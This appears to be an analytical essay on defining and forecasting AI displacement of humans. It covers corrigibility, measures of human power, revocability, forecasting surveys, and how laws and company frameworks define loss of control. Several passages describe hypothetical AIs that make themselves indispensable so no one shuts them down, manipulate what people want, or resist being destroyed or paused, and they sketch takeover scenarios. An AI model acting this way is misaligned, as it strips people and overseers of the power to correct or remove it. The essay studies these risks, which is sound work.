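Non-obstruction has a loophole because it doesn't require caution. Suppose the town's AI has made itself indispensable by also running the water supply, which nobody else knows how to do. The AI obeys every instruction it receives and would shut down if the council asked, but the council never asks because it would rather put up with a mine than lose its water.

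The proofs also distinguish obeying people from serving them well. In one version of the chatbot example, the AI manipulates the user, works out what she values, and does the opposite of what she tells it. It still stops when stopping is best for her, so she gets a good result. But if all she wanted was obedience, she would get the worst result. In the town, such an AI might trick residents into asking for a road and then build the park they would have preferred.

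Vigilance and caution are hard to check because both depend on what is really good for the person. Carey and Everitt point out that if designers could fully specify that, they could build an AI to pursue it directly, and instructions would matter much less. Obedience is easier to test. In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) defines a corrigible goal as one that gives an AI no incentive to avoid shutdown or proper changes to its goals. He trains systems on how well each action would serve the original goal if they rejected any changes. In navigation puzzles and on coding tasks, these systems accepted shutdown and new goals, and still performed well when nobody changed anything. These results are encouraging evidence of obedience, but they don't show whether a town could manage without its AI.

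### Counting the goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, measure a person's power by the effective number of goals she could reach. For each possible goal, they take the probability *p* that she would reach it if she tried. In the version they prefer, her power is

log₂(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Power is measured in bits. Someone who can reliably get either of two things has one bit of power, and someone who can reliably get any of four has two. Squaring the probability of reaching each goal gives less weight to the less certain ones.

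The possible goals in the town are a park, a road and a mine. With an AI that will build a park or a road on request, the sum is 1 + 1 + 0, so residents have one bit. With an AI that will dig a mine whatever they want, the sum is 0 + 0 + 1, so they have zero bits. The measure distinguishes the two cases because it uses what the AI would do. Oberman's measure, extended to an AI with diggers, would not distinguish them, because residents can't guarantee a park or a road against an AI that could always choose the mine.

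Heitzig and Potham's formula gives an odd answer when people don't know which AI they have. If the two AIs are equally likely, residents have a 50% chance of reaching whichever goal they choose. The sum is then 0.75 and their power is about −0.4 bits. The formula penalises unpredictability so heavily that this is lower than their power when the AI is certain to take over and build the mine. The formula works better as a test if power is calculated separately for each AI. The average is then half a bit, which is more sensible.

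Unlike a survey of people's opinions, the measure counts goals they might have as well as those they do have, so an AI can't raise their score by persuading them to want a mine.

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) also gives a formula for combining different people's scores, with most weight on those with the least power. With one choice of settings, 100 residents with one bit each have a combined score of about −5.6. If three of them gain unlimited power and the other 97 drop to zero, the score falls to about −6.6. The mayor's city would therefore score badly, however much the mayor and the developers could achieve.

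Heitzig and Potham want AI systems to increase human power, not just measure it. In all five training runs of a simple simulation, a robot with this objective learned to fetch a key, unlock a door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. But they conclude in their 2026 paper that such an AI would probably let people pause it but prevent them from destroying it, because destroying it would permanently deprive them of its help. If people relied on it enough, it might not even let them pause it. People could therefore score high on power while being unable to get rid of the AI that raised their score.

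### Taking power back

Revocability is whether people could in practice take back a power they have handed over. It is easier to test than most of these ideas. A hospital could run without its AI for a weekend, or a council could have human planners draw up the next district. Such exercises need to test more than whether the AI can be switched off. Carey and Everitt note that switching off an AI that runs an electricity network might be dangerous, and that switching off one that has passed its work to other systems might achieve nothing. They say that shutdown should ideally end the AI's influence and return control to people responsibly.

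A successful weekend test is also weak evidence of how people would cope in a crisis. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm's view that control can be more or less robust, and warn that people can lose the ability to change their goals by giving up after one failure. A council that dismissed its AI, suffered two days of power cuts and reinstated it might never try again, even if a second attempt would have worked.

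The point of no return may be hard to notice because the electricity supply, for example, could continue without interruption. Suppose a country has 10,000 engineers who can run its grid without AI, and would need at least 2,000 of them to do so. It stops training new ones, and 5% of those remaining leave each year. After about 31 years, it has too few to take over immediately. It can still recover, because the remaining engineers can teach others while the AI keeps the grid running. Recovery becomes much harder when nobody is left to teach, and may become impossible if the AI would resist it.

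*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up their authority. It repeats Kulveit and colleagues' call for research into the thresholds beyond which human influence is critically compromised, and suggests that long-term studies of systems might reveal the loss before its worst effects occur. In the toy country, counting qualified engineers each year would be more informative than counting power cuts.

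*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses two quantities to distinguish a present loss of influence from a permanent one. The first, *H*, runs from 0, for no meaningful human agency, to 1, for strong influence over what happens. For *H* to be high, people must be able to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements, but they don't have to supervise every action. The second, *Q*, is the probability that people avoid permanently losing that agency, given a specified AI-related danger.

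A city that has delegated almost everything but keeps trained planners might have an *H* of 0.2 and a *Q* of 0.95. A country that makes all its own decisions but depends on an unbeatable military AI might have an *H* of 0.9 and a *Q* of 0.5. The city has less influence now, but the country is more likely to lose its influence for good. These numbers are invented, and nobody has calibrated the scale for *H* or settled how to combine different people's influence. Neither a very low *Q* nor a failure to recover by a particular date would prove that the loss had become permanent.

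Revocability has other limits as a test. If a mining AI dug up the field overnight, dismissing it in the morning would not restore the field. A transfer can also be irrevocable and still voluntary, as the islanders' gift was. And if only the mayor can dismiss an AI, the tenants cannot revoke its power themselves.

### Successors people would still approve of

None of these tests can distinguish Eastholm from Westholm, because the difference is how the AIs came to power. Greenblatt's remaining test, which covers this, is whether people intended the AIs to be their successors and, if so, whether those who appointed them would later wish they had better-aligned AIs or had kept control.

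The appointment should leave records, such as a contract or a vote. Researchers could also interview the people who made it, and would need to ask what they regretted. Residents who asked for a road and then hated the noise might wish they had chosen a park, but the AI did what they had asked for. If the AI had built the road through a school because it cared only about traffic, they could reasonably wish they had appointed a different AI.

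The test is less useful if the people who appointed the AI are dead. It also can't settle who should have had a say, because a company's directors might still be happy with an AI they imposed on everyone else.

An AI could also obtain approval that means very little. If the mining AI hid that its mine would poison the river, giving residents full information would solve the problem. Full information would help less if the AI had spent ten years teaching them to love mines, because they might know all about the river and still approve.

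The changed-wish test can fail in the same way if investigators imagine the change too late. Suppose residents wanted a park ten years ago, but the AI, which always obeys the final vote, has since persuaded them to vote for a mine. If they had switched back to the park on the morning of the vote, the AI would have built it, so they appear to be in control. But if they had wanted a road ten years ago instead of a park, the AI would still have persuaded them to want a mine. Investigators need to imagine that residents had different wishes before the AI began to influence them.

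Formal definitions don't fully remove this problem. Carey and Everitt's conditions prevent an AI from deceiving or threatening people to avoid shutdown, but not from influencing what they want in other matters. People would have good reason to leave on an AI that could cure cancer, even if it was also manipulating them into giving it more computing power. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that an AI maximising human power might mislead people about how others will behave, if the false belief helped the misled people reach their goals.

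Comparing people who use an AI with similar people who don't could reveal some manipulation. Suppose approval of mining rises from 20% to 90% in districts that use the AI, and from 20% to 30% in similar districts that don't. The AI probably caused most of the difference, but it may have done so by telling people true things about mining. Researchers could explain the AI's methods to residents and ask whether they still approved of mining. This test works only while some people can judge those methods with values the AI didn't give them. Once everyone has grown up with the AI, a record of what people wanted before it was introduced may be the best evidence left, although those earlier wishes weren't necessarily wiser.

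### The cases side by side

In this table, "yes" means the sign of displacement or takeover is present. In the hostile takeover, AIs seize power and keep it for their own purposes.

| Sign | Loyal advisers | Merging | Chosen successors | Hostile takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs are as far ahead of present-day humans as humans are of field mice | Possibly | Possibly, but the AIs may be our descendants | Possibly | Probably |
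| AIs control most resources | Not on paper, though their advice may direct them | Depends on who counts as AI | Yes, if people hand them over | Yes |
| AIs could easily kill or torture humans | Only if they also run weapons or vital services | Enhanced people might be able to harm others | Probably, if any humans remain | Yes |
| Changing what humans want changes little | No | Unclear, because the wishes may be partly artificial | No for an agent, yes for an heir that ignores them | Yes |
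| Humans can't take power back | No, while they keep the skills and alternatives | Partly, since they can't restore replaced tissue | No for an agent, usually yes for an heir | Yes |
| Humans never agreed, or would regret agreeing | No, unless the advisers manipulated them | Later generations may never have had a choice | No, if those who chose still approve | Yes |

A hostile takeover would probably show every sign, so the tests differ mainly in their results for the other cases. Loyal advisers show few of the signs as long as people can still dismiss them. For chosen successors, the results depend on whether the AI is an agent, a trustee or an heir. Merging is the hardest case to assess because most of the tests rely on investigators being able to tell humans and AIs apart. Heitzig and Potham likewise accept that applying their measure on a very large scale could raise the problem of who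 counts as human.

### A combined definition

A workable definition should name the people and the decisions it concerns. We could say that AI has displaced a group from a set of decisions if three conditions hold.

1. AI systems settle most of those decisions in practice.
2. The results would be much the same if the group had wanted something different before the AIs began to influence it.
3. The group could not take the decisions back with the people, knowledge and time it has.

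It would also be a takeover if the group had not knowingly and willingly handed over the decisions. Following Greenblatt, forecasters could include cases where the group agreed to appoint AIs so misaligned that its members would regret the choice if they understood it and the AIs had not shaped their judgement. Forecasters who want to count temporary displacement could drop the third condition.

By this definition, the coastal city has delegated its planning, because a council with different aims would get different plans. The islanders' AI heir displaces them without a takeover, but an AI that a company's directors put in power takes over from everyone else. The definition can't settle the case of merging until somebody decides which descendants belong to the group, but it can be applied to people who haven't merged.

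Forecasters would have to put numbers on "most" and "much the same", and Greenblatt himself thought it unfortunate that a usable definition had to be so complex. Sparrow would have a deeper objection, because under this definition a friendly AI that nobody could resist would not have displaced anyone as long as it did what people wanted. Anyone who shares that concern should also ask what would happen if the AI's aims changed, but report the answer separately, because combining the two results would make the town whose AI builds its park look the same as the town that gets a mine.

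## How the definition changes forecasts

Two forecasters can agree on everything that will happen and still disagree about when AI will displace humans if they count different events as displacement. This makes forecasts hard to compare, including the median years of 2045 and 2450 from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) study.

### What the 2023 study measured

FRI ran the study from 1 April to 31 May 2023, soon after GPT-4 became available, and picked participants who disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the 11 sceptics had all given AI less than a 1% chance of causing human extinction by 2100 in an earlier FRI tournament. Nine were superforecasters, people with an exceptional forecasting record, and two were domain experts. The 11 worried participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and FRI expected them to put the chance of an AI-caused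 existential catastrophe above 10%. Because the study chose two opposed groups, its medians are a poor guide to what experts in general believed.

The groups argued for eight weeks on a forum and in about 35 moderated video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31, but the groups' forecasts hardly converged. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. One worried participant lowered their estimate because they had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to AI takeover. They may have thought humans were just as likely to lose power as before, even though their forecast looked more hopeful.

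The two groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about more kinds of harm over a longer period. The list included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in well-being so severe that people in the median country would rate their lives below 4 out of 10. (The median country in 2020–2022, Bolivia, scored about 5.7.) The worried group's median answer implied a 40% chance of at least one of these harms within 1,000 years, and the sceptics' implied 30%.

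The worried group's figure had been about 170 times the sceptics', but with the longer list of harms and the later deadline it was only a third higher. Most of the change came from the longer list. For harms on that list before 2100, the worried group's median was already 35% and the sceptics' 7.6%, a ratio of less than five. The harm sceptics thought most likely by 2100, with a median of 4%, was that people would use AI to make life miserable for others, for example through a worldwide surveillance state. Humans would still be in charge in that case, as they are in the mayor's city.

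Even the longer list leaves out a loss of influence that people don't mind. If AI decided everything and people rated their lives at 9 out of 10, none of the listed harms would have happened. The worried group gave a median chance of 38% to a future in which people deploy powerful AI by 2100, the population doesn't collapse and well-being is above 8. Since the group's median year for displacement was 2045, some members probably thought that AI could displace humans and still leave people with very high well-being.

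The sceptics expected displacement so late partly because they thought that some important tasks might need people long after AI could do 95% of cognitive work, and that capable robots would take longer to develop than capable software. They also gave a higher chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not use it widely, with a median of about 20%, compared with 4% in the worried group.

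A sceptic who expected humans and AI to merge gradually could give a date centuries away, when the merging would be complete, or answer "never" because no one would have been displaced. Three of the 11 sceptics answered "never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that they thought displacement was less than 50% likely.

### Takeovers that the main question missed

Greenblatt estimated that FRI's definition of existential catastrophe covered only about a quarter of the AI catastrophe he expected. He described five takeovers that the definition leaves out under the summary by Rosenberg and colleagues, and humanity loses control over the future in all five.

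FRI's other questions would cover some of these takeovers. One was about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people within five years. That would cover the takeover in which AIs freeze a small remnant of humanity, and the violent one with many survivors if it killed nearly five billion people. The question about well-being might cover the people whom AIs keep to gloat over. But none of the questions about harm would cover AIs that gained power through alliances or ordinary work. The displacement statement would cover all five takeovers, but also loyal advisers.

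Greenblatt was describing his own expectations, and he noticed that the worried participants expected far more killing than he did. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100 was 32%. Rosenberg replied that FRI's definition seemed to have captured much of the risk as these participants saw it. Multiplying the worried group's 20% by four to correct for the missing scenarios would therefore be a mistake.

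In a separate question, FRI asked whether world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2070, but excluded anything produced by AI outside human control. Because of that exclusion, the boom that Greenblatt expected after a takeover would not count, however large it was.

One worried participant, whom FRI calls Stella, noticed this clause and took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control powerful AI. She put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if the growth happened and about 20% if it didn't. Another, Vincent, took growth as a sign that AI had become powerful enough to be dangerous, and put the chance at 60% with the growth and 14% without it. Across both groups, ten participants thought such growth would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought less likely, and four thought it would make no difference.

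### One set of beliefs, several forecasts

As a toy example, suppose a forecaster called Nadia considers five possible situations in 2100.

- AI has seized power against people's wishes (20%).
- People defer to AI advisers on almost everything (25%).
- People have merged with machines (10%).
- People have handed over to AI successors they chose (15%).
- Humans still direct events themselves (30%).

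Nadia's forecast of displacement depends on the definition, even though she expects the same future in each case. If displacement includes every case in which AI makes most of the decisions, her forecast is 70%. If she regards people who have merged with machines as human, it drops to 60%, and if she also follows Greenblatt in counting chosen successors as human, it drops to 45%. If she counts only hostile takeovers, it is 20%.

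A second forecaster with the same beliefs might exclude deference, reasoning that people's aims still decide what happens, but include merging and chosen successors. This forecaster would also arrive at 45%, since 20 + 10 + 15 equals 20 + 25. The two forecasts would average 45% and appear to agree perfectly, but the forecasters would disagree about whether displacement had happened in futures to which they both assign a combined probability of 50%.

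Under the combined definition, AI has displaced humans only if people's earlier wishes make little difference and they can't take the decisions back. Nadia would therefore need to split her categories further. Leaving merging aside, she would answer 35% if all the chosen successors were heirs who ignored people's wishes and all the advisers were responsive and easy to dismiss. If the successors were instead agents whom people could dismiss, she would answer 20%.

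Which of these numbers is useful depends on the decision. A government needs Nadia's 20% to decide how much to spend on preventing an AI coup. If it is deciding whether to keep training officials who can work without AI, it should also consider the 25% for deference, even if it expects the advice to be excellent.

### How a date becomes "never"

FRI asked for a year instead of a probability, and the definition affects years in a less obvious way. Suppose Nadia also estimates how likely each outcome is by various dates, and thinks anything that hasn't happened by 2100 never will. The table adds up her estimates under four definitions. The median year is when her total reaches 50%, assuming the chances rise evenly between the dates shown. The last column gives the median year if she assumes displacement happens eventually.

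| What counts as displacement | By 2040 | By 2060 | By 2080 | By 2100 | Median year | Median year if it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four AI outcomes | 20% | 45% | 61% | 70% | 2066 | 2052 |
| All except merging | 20% | 43% | 55% | 60% | 2072 | 2049 |
| Hostile takeover and deference | 20% | 36% | 43% | 45% | Never | 2043 |
| Hostile takeover only | 10% | 16% | 19% | 20% | Never | 2040 |

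Nadia's beliefs stay the same, but her median year changes from 2066 to "never" under the narrower definitions because her total probability of displacement never reaches 50%. "Never" is also very uninformative, because she would give that answer whether she thought displacement had a 45% chance or a 1% chance.

The last column moves in the opposite direction. Merging and chosen successors come late in Nadia's forecast, so leaving them out makes the remaining kinds of displacement earlier on average. She would seem relaxed about AI to someone who heard only her answer of "never", and alarmed to someone who heard only "2040".

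A group's median can jump in the same way. The median of 11 answers is the sixth when they are ranked from earliest to latest. Three of FRI's 11 sceptics answered "never", so if three more had done the same, the group's median would have changed from 2450 to "never". Each of the additional three might only have had to lower their estimate of the chance of displacement from 51% to 49%.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has since used a better format for a different question, about artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that can do at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation better than a very good human professional, at no more than five times the cost. FRI asked its panel for the chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI existed, and separately for the year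 in which this would happen if it did. The experts' median answers were an 80% chance and the year 2050.

If we treat these medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. That is when the experts' conditional forecast, which rises from 50% by 2050 to 75% by 2065, reaches 62.5%, and 62.5% of the 80% is 50%. If the experts lowered the 80% to 49%, they would no longer have an overall median year before 2100, but their median year if it happened could still be 2050. Reporting both numbers shows which belief has changed. The same format would work for displacement if forecasters knew which outcomes to count.

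### What other forecasters have asked

The largest surveys of AI researchers combine extinction and loss of power in a single question. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers for the research group AI Impacts. They asked some respondents how likely AI was to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. They asked others how likely this was to result from people's inability to control advanced AI, and the median was 10%. The second question covers only one way this could happen, so its median should have been lower. Mentioning control seems to have made the danger easier to imagine.

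The word "similarly" is also open to interpretation. Respondents might disagree about whether humans who keep the Earth while AI takes the rest of the galaxy have suffered something similar to extinction or have fared well.

Wording had a large effect on dates in the same survey. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. When the question was about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so it is hard to see why automating them should take 69 years longer. A question about who determines the future is much vaguer than either, so its answers are probably at least as sensitive to wording.

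In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated losing power from the judgement that this would be bad. He multiplied the probabilities of six steps. The first five run from people becoming able to build capable, goal-directed AI to such systems permanently disempowering nearly all of humanity. The sixth, to which he gave 95%, is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. He put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2070 at about 5%, and later raised it to more than 10%.

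Carlsmith's last step makes little difference to his result because his earlier steps cover only AIs that seek power in ways nobody intended, which excludes loyal advisers and chosen successors. If he had asked about displacement in general, the last step would have mattered much more, since readers disagree about whether futures shaped by such advisers or successors are bad.

Paul Christiano's estimates of the chance of disaster in *My views on "doom"* (2023) range from 11% to 46%, depending on what counts as disaster. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, made up of 15% for takeover by AI systems that people build and 7% for takeover by smarter systems that those AIs might build later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, including an 11% chance that they would die because of a takeover.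 He gave a 46% chance that humanity would do irreversible damage to its future in that period, which includes mistakes such as creating a permanent dystopia.

Deadlines make such estimates even harder to compare. Suppose another researcher warned of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Her warning wouldn't be a prediction that most people will die, and it couldn't be compared directly with Christiano's 22%, because "high" isn't a number and his estimate had no three-year limit. But if she meant around 20%, she would be much more worried than he was in 2023, because he spread a similar risk over a much longer period.

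### Thresholds for catastrophe and control

Recent panels have mostly asked about damage, but with very different thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2050 that killed more than 10% of humanity within five years was 1% if AI progressed slowly and 5% if it progressed rapidly. Either event could be called an AI disaster, but the forecasts are consistent because 10% of humanity is about 800 million people.

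Researchers also use "catastrophe" for very different amounts of harm. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that 272 experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. In that survey, a financial loss of more than $100 billion qualified as a catastrophe. In FRI's 2023 study, the economy had to stay collapsed for a million years.

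None of these thresholds measures influence. FRI's panel came somewhat closer by using a scale of how much a technology changes society. Electricity is at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, the panel's experts gave AI an 11% chance of reaching level 10 by 2040. An AI with that much impact might well be the main force shaping the future, but it could also reach level 10 while carrying out human plans.

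Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues did ask about control in their survey for *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). The 111 respondents work on American national security, and most are current or former US officials. When they ranked threats from AI, 39% put humans gradually ceding agency to AI systems among their top three. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of the results, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), 33% expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way for humans to regain control.

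That 33% is a share of respondents, not a probability. The other two-thirds might have thought this almost impossible or only slightly less likely than not. In *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, Mauro (2026) quotes the survey's lead author as saying that respondents were "very confident" it would happen within ten years, but a third of the group is too few to justify that summary. In the same answer, the lead author said that a "sizable minority" feared humans losing control of AI, which fits the figure much better. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so the survey may also overrepresent people who consider AI an important policy issue.

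The answers about ceding agency and losing control may describe different futures. *AI Loss of Control Risk*, by the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank behind the survey, defines loss of control as an AI system going so far beyond its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or undo unwanted results. If officials gladly let AI make more and more of their decisions, and liked the results, they would have ceded agency without losing control in this sense. Nadia would include that future in her 25% for deference, and might not count it as displacement.

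Questions on forecasting sites tend to be easier to check but further from the subject. One that FRI used in 2023, from the site Metaculus, was whether an AI system with robotic hands would assemble a detailed model of a Ferrari from written instructions by 2030. A judge could settle this by watching a video. But one sceptic, who gave it a 75% chance, said their estimate of the chance of catastrophe would be 1.1% either way.

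Past accuracy doesn't settle which group to believe about displacement. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compares superforecasters and domain experts on 38 questions from the earlier FRI tournament whose answers were known by mid-2025. The two groups did about equally well overall. Even if one had clearly done better, that would only have shown greater skill at predicting events three years ahead, while the disagreement about displacement covers four centuries.

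### Who could judge that displacement had happened

FRI's test is whether respondents would later agree that displacement had happened. It doesn't work for the sceptics' median date, 2450, because all the respondents will be dead by then. It may not work for the earlier date, 2045, either, because a respondent might by then form most of her opinions with the help of an AI adviser, including her opinion about whether AI was in charge.

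A panel that votes, like the one FRI uses for AGI, would not depend on one person. But its members would probably rely on AI too, to assess millions of decisions by companies and governments. Researchers already use AI for smaller jobs of this kind. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues used language models to help find themes in respondents' written answers, and then members of the team read the full answers to check the results. That check was feasible for 111 questionnaires, but people could not read the records of every finance ministry in the world.

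A toy example shows how this reliance could make a panel's verdict uninformative. Suppose an independent panel would recognise displacement 80% of the time if it had happened, and would wrongly declare it 10% of the time if it hadn't. Someone who began with a 50% estimate that displacement had happened and heard the panel say "no" should lower it to about 18%. Now suppose the panel's AI advisers assure it that humans are in charge, so that it declares displacement only 10% of the time whether it has happened or not. Hearing "no" should then leave her estimate at 50%, because the panel would have been just as likely to say it in either case.

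Even if the advisers were honest, they might treat a minister's signature as proof that she had made the decision, and every panel member who consulted them would make the same mistake. The panel's many judgments would then amount to a single opinion, as with the growers who all adopted one frost forecast.

Choosing judges whom both sides trust is difficult even without AI. FRI asked participants to imagine that, by 2030, experts chosen by the worried group would agree that somebody had found a theoretical solution to AI alignment. This would have cut the worried group's median estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 25% to 2%, but wouldn't have changed the sceptics' median. Rosenberg and colleagues report that two participants also suspected that organisations working on AI safety had an incentive to conclude that AI systems had dangerous abilities. A panel judging whether AI had displaced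 humans would face similar suspicions, and its members might also work for companies that sold the AI advisers.

One partial solution is to agree on the evidence in advance and make it simple enough for people to check by hand. Judges could check whether a sample of cities had run their services for a month without AI, and whether those cities' plans had changed after voters elected a different party. They could also write down their own verdicts before consulting any AI, then compare the advice of systems from rival companies. Repeating the exercise every few years would be sensible, starting while plenty of people can still do the work themselves. If a verdict of "not yet" in 2050 seemed suspicious, people could then compare it with the same verdict from 2030.

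Simple criteria can miss what people wanted to know. FRI asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. FRI reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This was a major government intervention, but it didn't count because the company had already released the models. A question about displacement could have the same problem if it required an AI to hold formal office, since AI could gain real authority over a government without being appointed to anything.

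Forecasting contests would have another problem with questions about hostile takeover. Participants usually earn money or reputation only after somebody settles a question. If AI seized power, there might be nobody left to reward the people who predicted it, so participants would have a reason to predict that humans would stay in charge, whatever they believed.

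## How laws, companies and governments draw the line

Lawmakers and companies have written rules about AI without waiting for a definition of displacement. Most of these rules concern "loss of control", which usually means an AI system escaping the control of the people running it. The rules hardly apply to a trusted AI adviser, however many decisions it ends up making, because it hasn't escaped anyone's control.

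### What counts as loss of control

The second International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, is the closest thing to an international consensus. According to the legal blog Inside Privacy, more than 100 experts wrote it, and it summarises evidence without recommending policies. Chin and colleagues describe its definition of loss of control as AI systems operating outside human control. The Safety Report adds that regaining control would be very hard or impossible. It treats threats to human autonomy separately, and heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026* lists these among the systemic risks, alongside effects on jobs.

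A coastal council that has followed its AI's advice two hundred times hasn't lost control in this sense, because it could still refuse the advice, though its habit of following it might count as a threat to autonomy. The islanders' AI heir does meet the definition, because it operates permanently outside human control, even though the islanders wanted that.

In the European Union, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out its safety rules. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The code defines loss of control as humans losing the ability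 to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Under this definition, humans would still control the AI that plans a city as long as its developer could switch it off, even if the council could no longer manage without it.

The code's definition gives a strange result for people who have merged with machines. Suppose a woman's implant runs on a company's model, which the company can modify or shut down at any time. By the code's standard, humans still control the model, even though the woman might reasonably feel that she does not control her own mind.

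California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It defines catastrophic risk mainly by the amount of harm, which must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. One way for such an incident to qualify is that a model evades the control of its developer or user. Developers must also report a loss of control that kills or injures somebody, though the law doesn't define "loss of control". If AIs gained most of the world's power through negotiation and ordinary work, as in one of Greenblatt's scenarios, the harm might never reach these thresholds.

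Company frameworks vary more. Chin and colleagues report that Meta's 2026 policy focuses on failures in the company's ability to understand and oversee its systems. Meta looks for AI abilities that would make such failures more likely, such as doing AI research autonomously or noticing tests and monitoring. Google DeepMind considers models that could undermine human control. Elon Musk's xAI treats loss of control and malicious use as the two main categories of risk, and measures tendencies such as deception and sycophancy.

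Sycophancy matters for advisers too, since an adviser can make people rely on it by flattering them. The rest of these frameworks mostly deals with systems that might resist their makers. The frameworks are much less useful against directors who vote to set an AI free, because deliberately giving up oversight isn't a failure of oversight, and the same directors can usually rewrite the policy.

| Would it count as loss of control? | Trusted adviser | Merged population | Chosen successor |
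|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | No, though it may threaten autonomy | Unclear, because the AI may be part of the people | Yes, if people could hardly regain control |
| EU code of practice | No, though manipulation is a separate risk | Only if nobody can control the models in people's devices | Yes, if nobody can direct, modify or stop it |
| California's SB 53 | No | No | Probably not, since an AI that people set free hasn't evaded them |
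| Company frameworks | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes if it undermines oversight, unclear if the company gives oversight up |

A yes-or-no answer is rather crude for such cases. Chin and colleagues also discuss Stix and colleagues (2025), who found no definition of loss of control that people could act on and proposed grading it by severity and persistence. The AI-related outage at Amazon was disruptive but not persistent. The islanders' heir is as persistent as possible, but to grade its severity, people using the scheme would have to decide whether severity means harm or lost influence. The heir isn't severe at all by the first meaning, because the islanders got what they wanted, but it is at the top of the scale by the second.

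Stix and colleagues also recommend considering where an AI works, what it can do there and what permissions it has. This advice is useful because it applies to a loyal AI as well as a hostile one. A hospital, for example, doesn't have to settle whether its AI has good intentions before deciding whether to let it order drugs.

The Institute for Security and Technology pays more attention to gradual change, and expects loss of control to emerge slowly as models influence social life, the economy and decision-making. But level 5 on its scale still requires broken controls and large-scale harm, so a country that happily left everything to good AI advisers wouldn't reach it.

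### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued about the prospect of people deliberately putting AI in charge. Mills (2026), in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, reported that some Anthropic employees had reached a consensus that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems instead of fighting to keep it. Her sources were people familiar with internal discussions.

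People who hold this view often argue from the example of self-driving cars. Once statistics show that these cars are safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less. Similarly, once AI can prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it do so would be irrational or even unethical.

Someone could accept the prediction in the reported view and hate its recommendation. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI lab who calls rule by a benevolent AI "not my preferred outcome" but can't see any other option once superintelligence exists. Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks this resignation is widespread. He told a Harvard audience that people in the industry expect machines to replace humans as the driving force behind society because they think it's inevitable, not because they think it's good (The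 Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026).

That is almost exactly the displacement the Forecasting Research Institute asked about. Ball later published the lecture in *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), noting that the views were his own. He works for one of Anthropic's main competitors, and neither his impression nor Teslo's conversation shows how many people in the industry agree.

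Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied to Axios the same day, writing that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Amodei compared the question to old arguments for autocracy and said that even if a central authority decided more efficiently, that wouldn't justify giving up self-determination. Axios stood by its report.

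Amodei accused Axios of confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task from beginning to end. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him calling the first "a terrible idea". In *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026), he says that giving AI more agency over tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software is clearly desirable in many cases and would save many lives. But he would accept slowing or stopping some uses to give people time to adapt to lost jobs, and limiting how far AI builds its own successors without supervision. The limit on AI building its successors would soon affect his own company, Anthropic. According to *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Anthropic said that Claude wrote over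 90% of its codebase in September.

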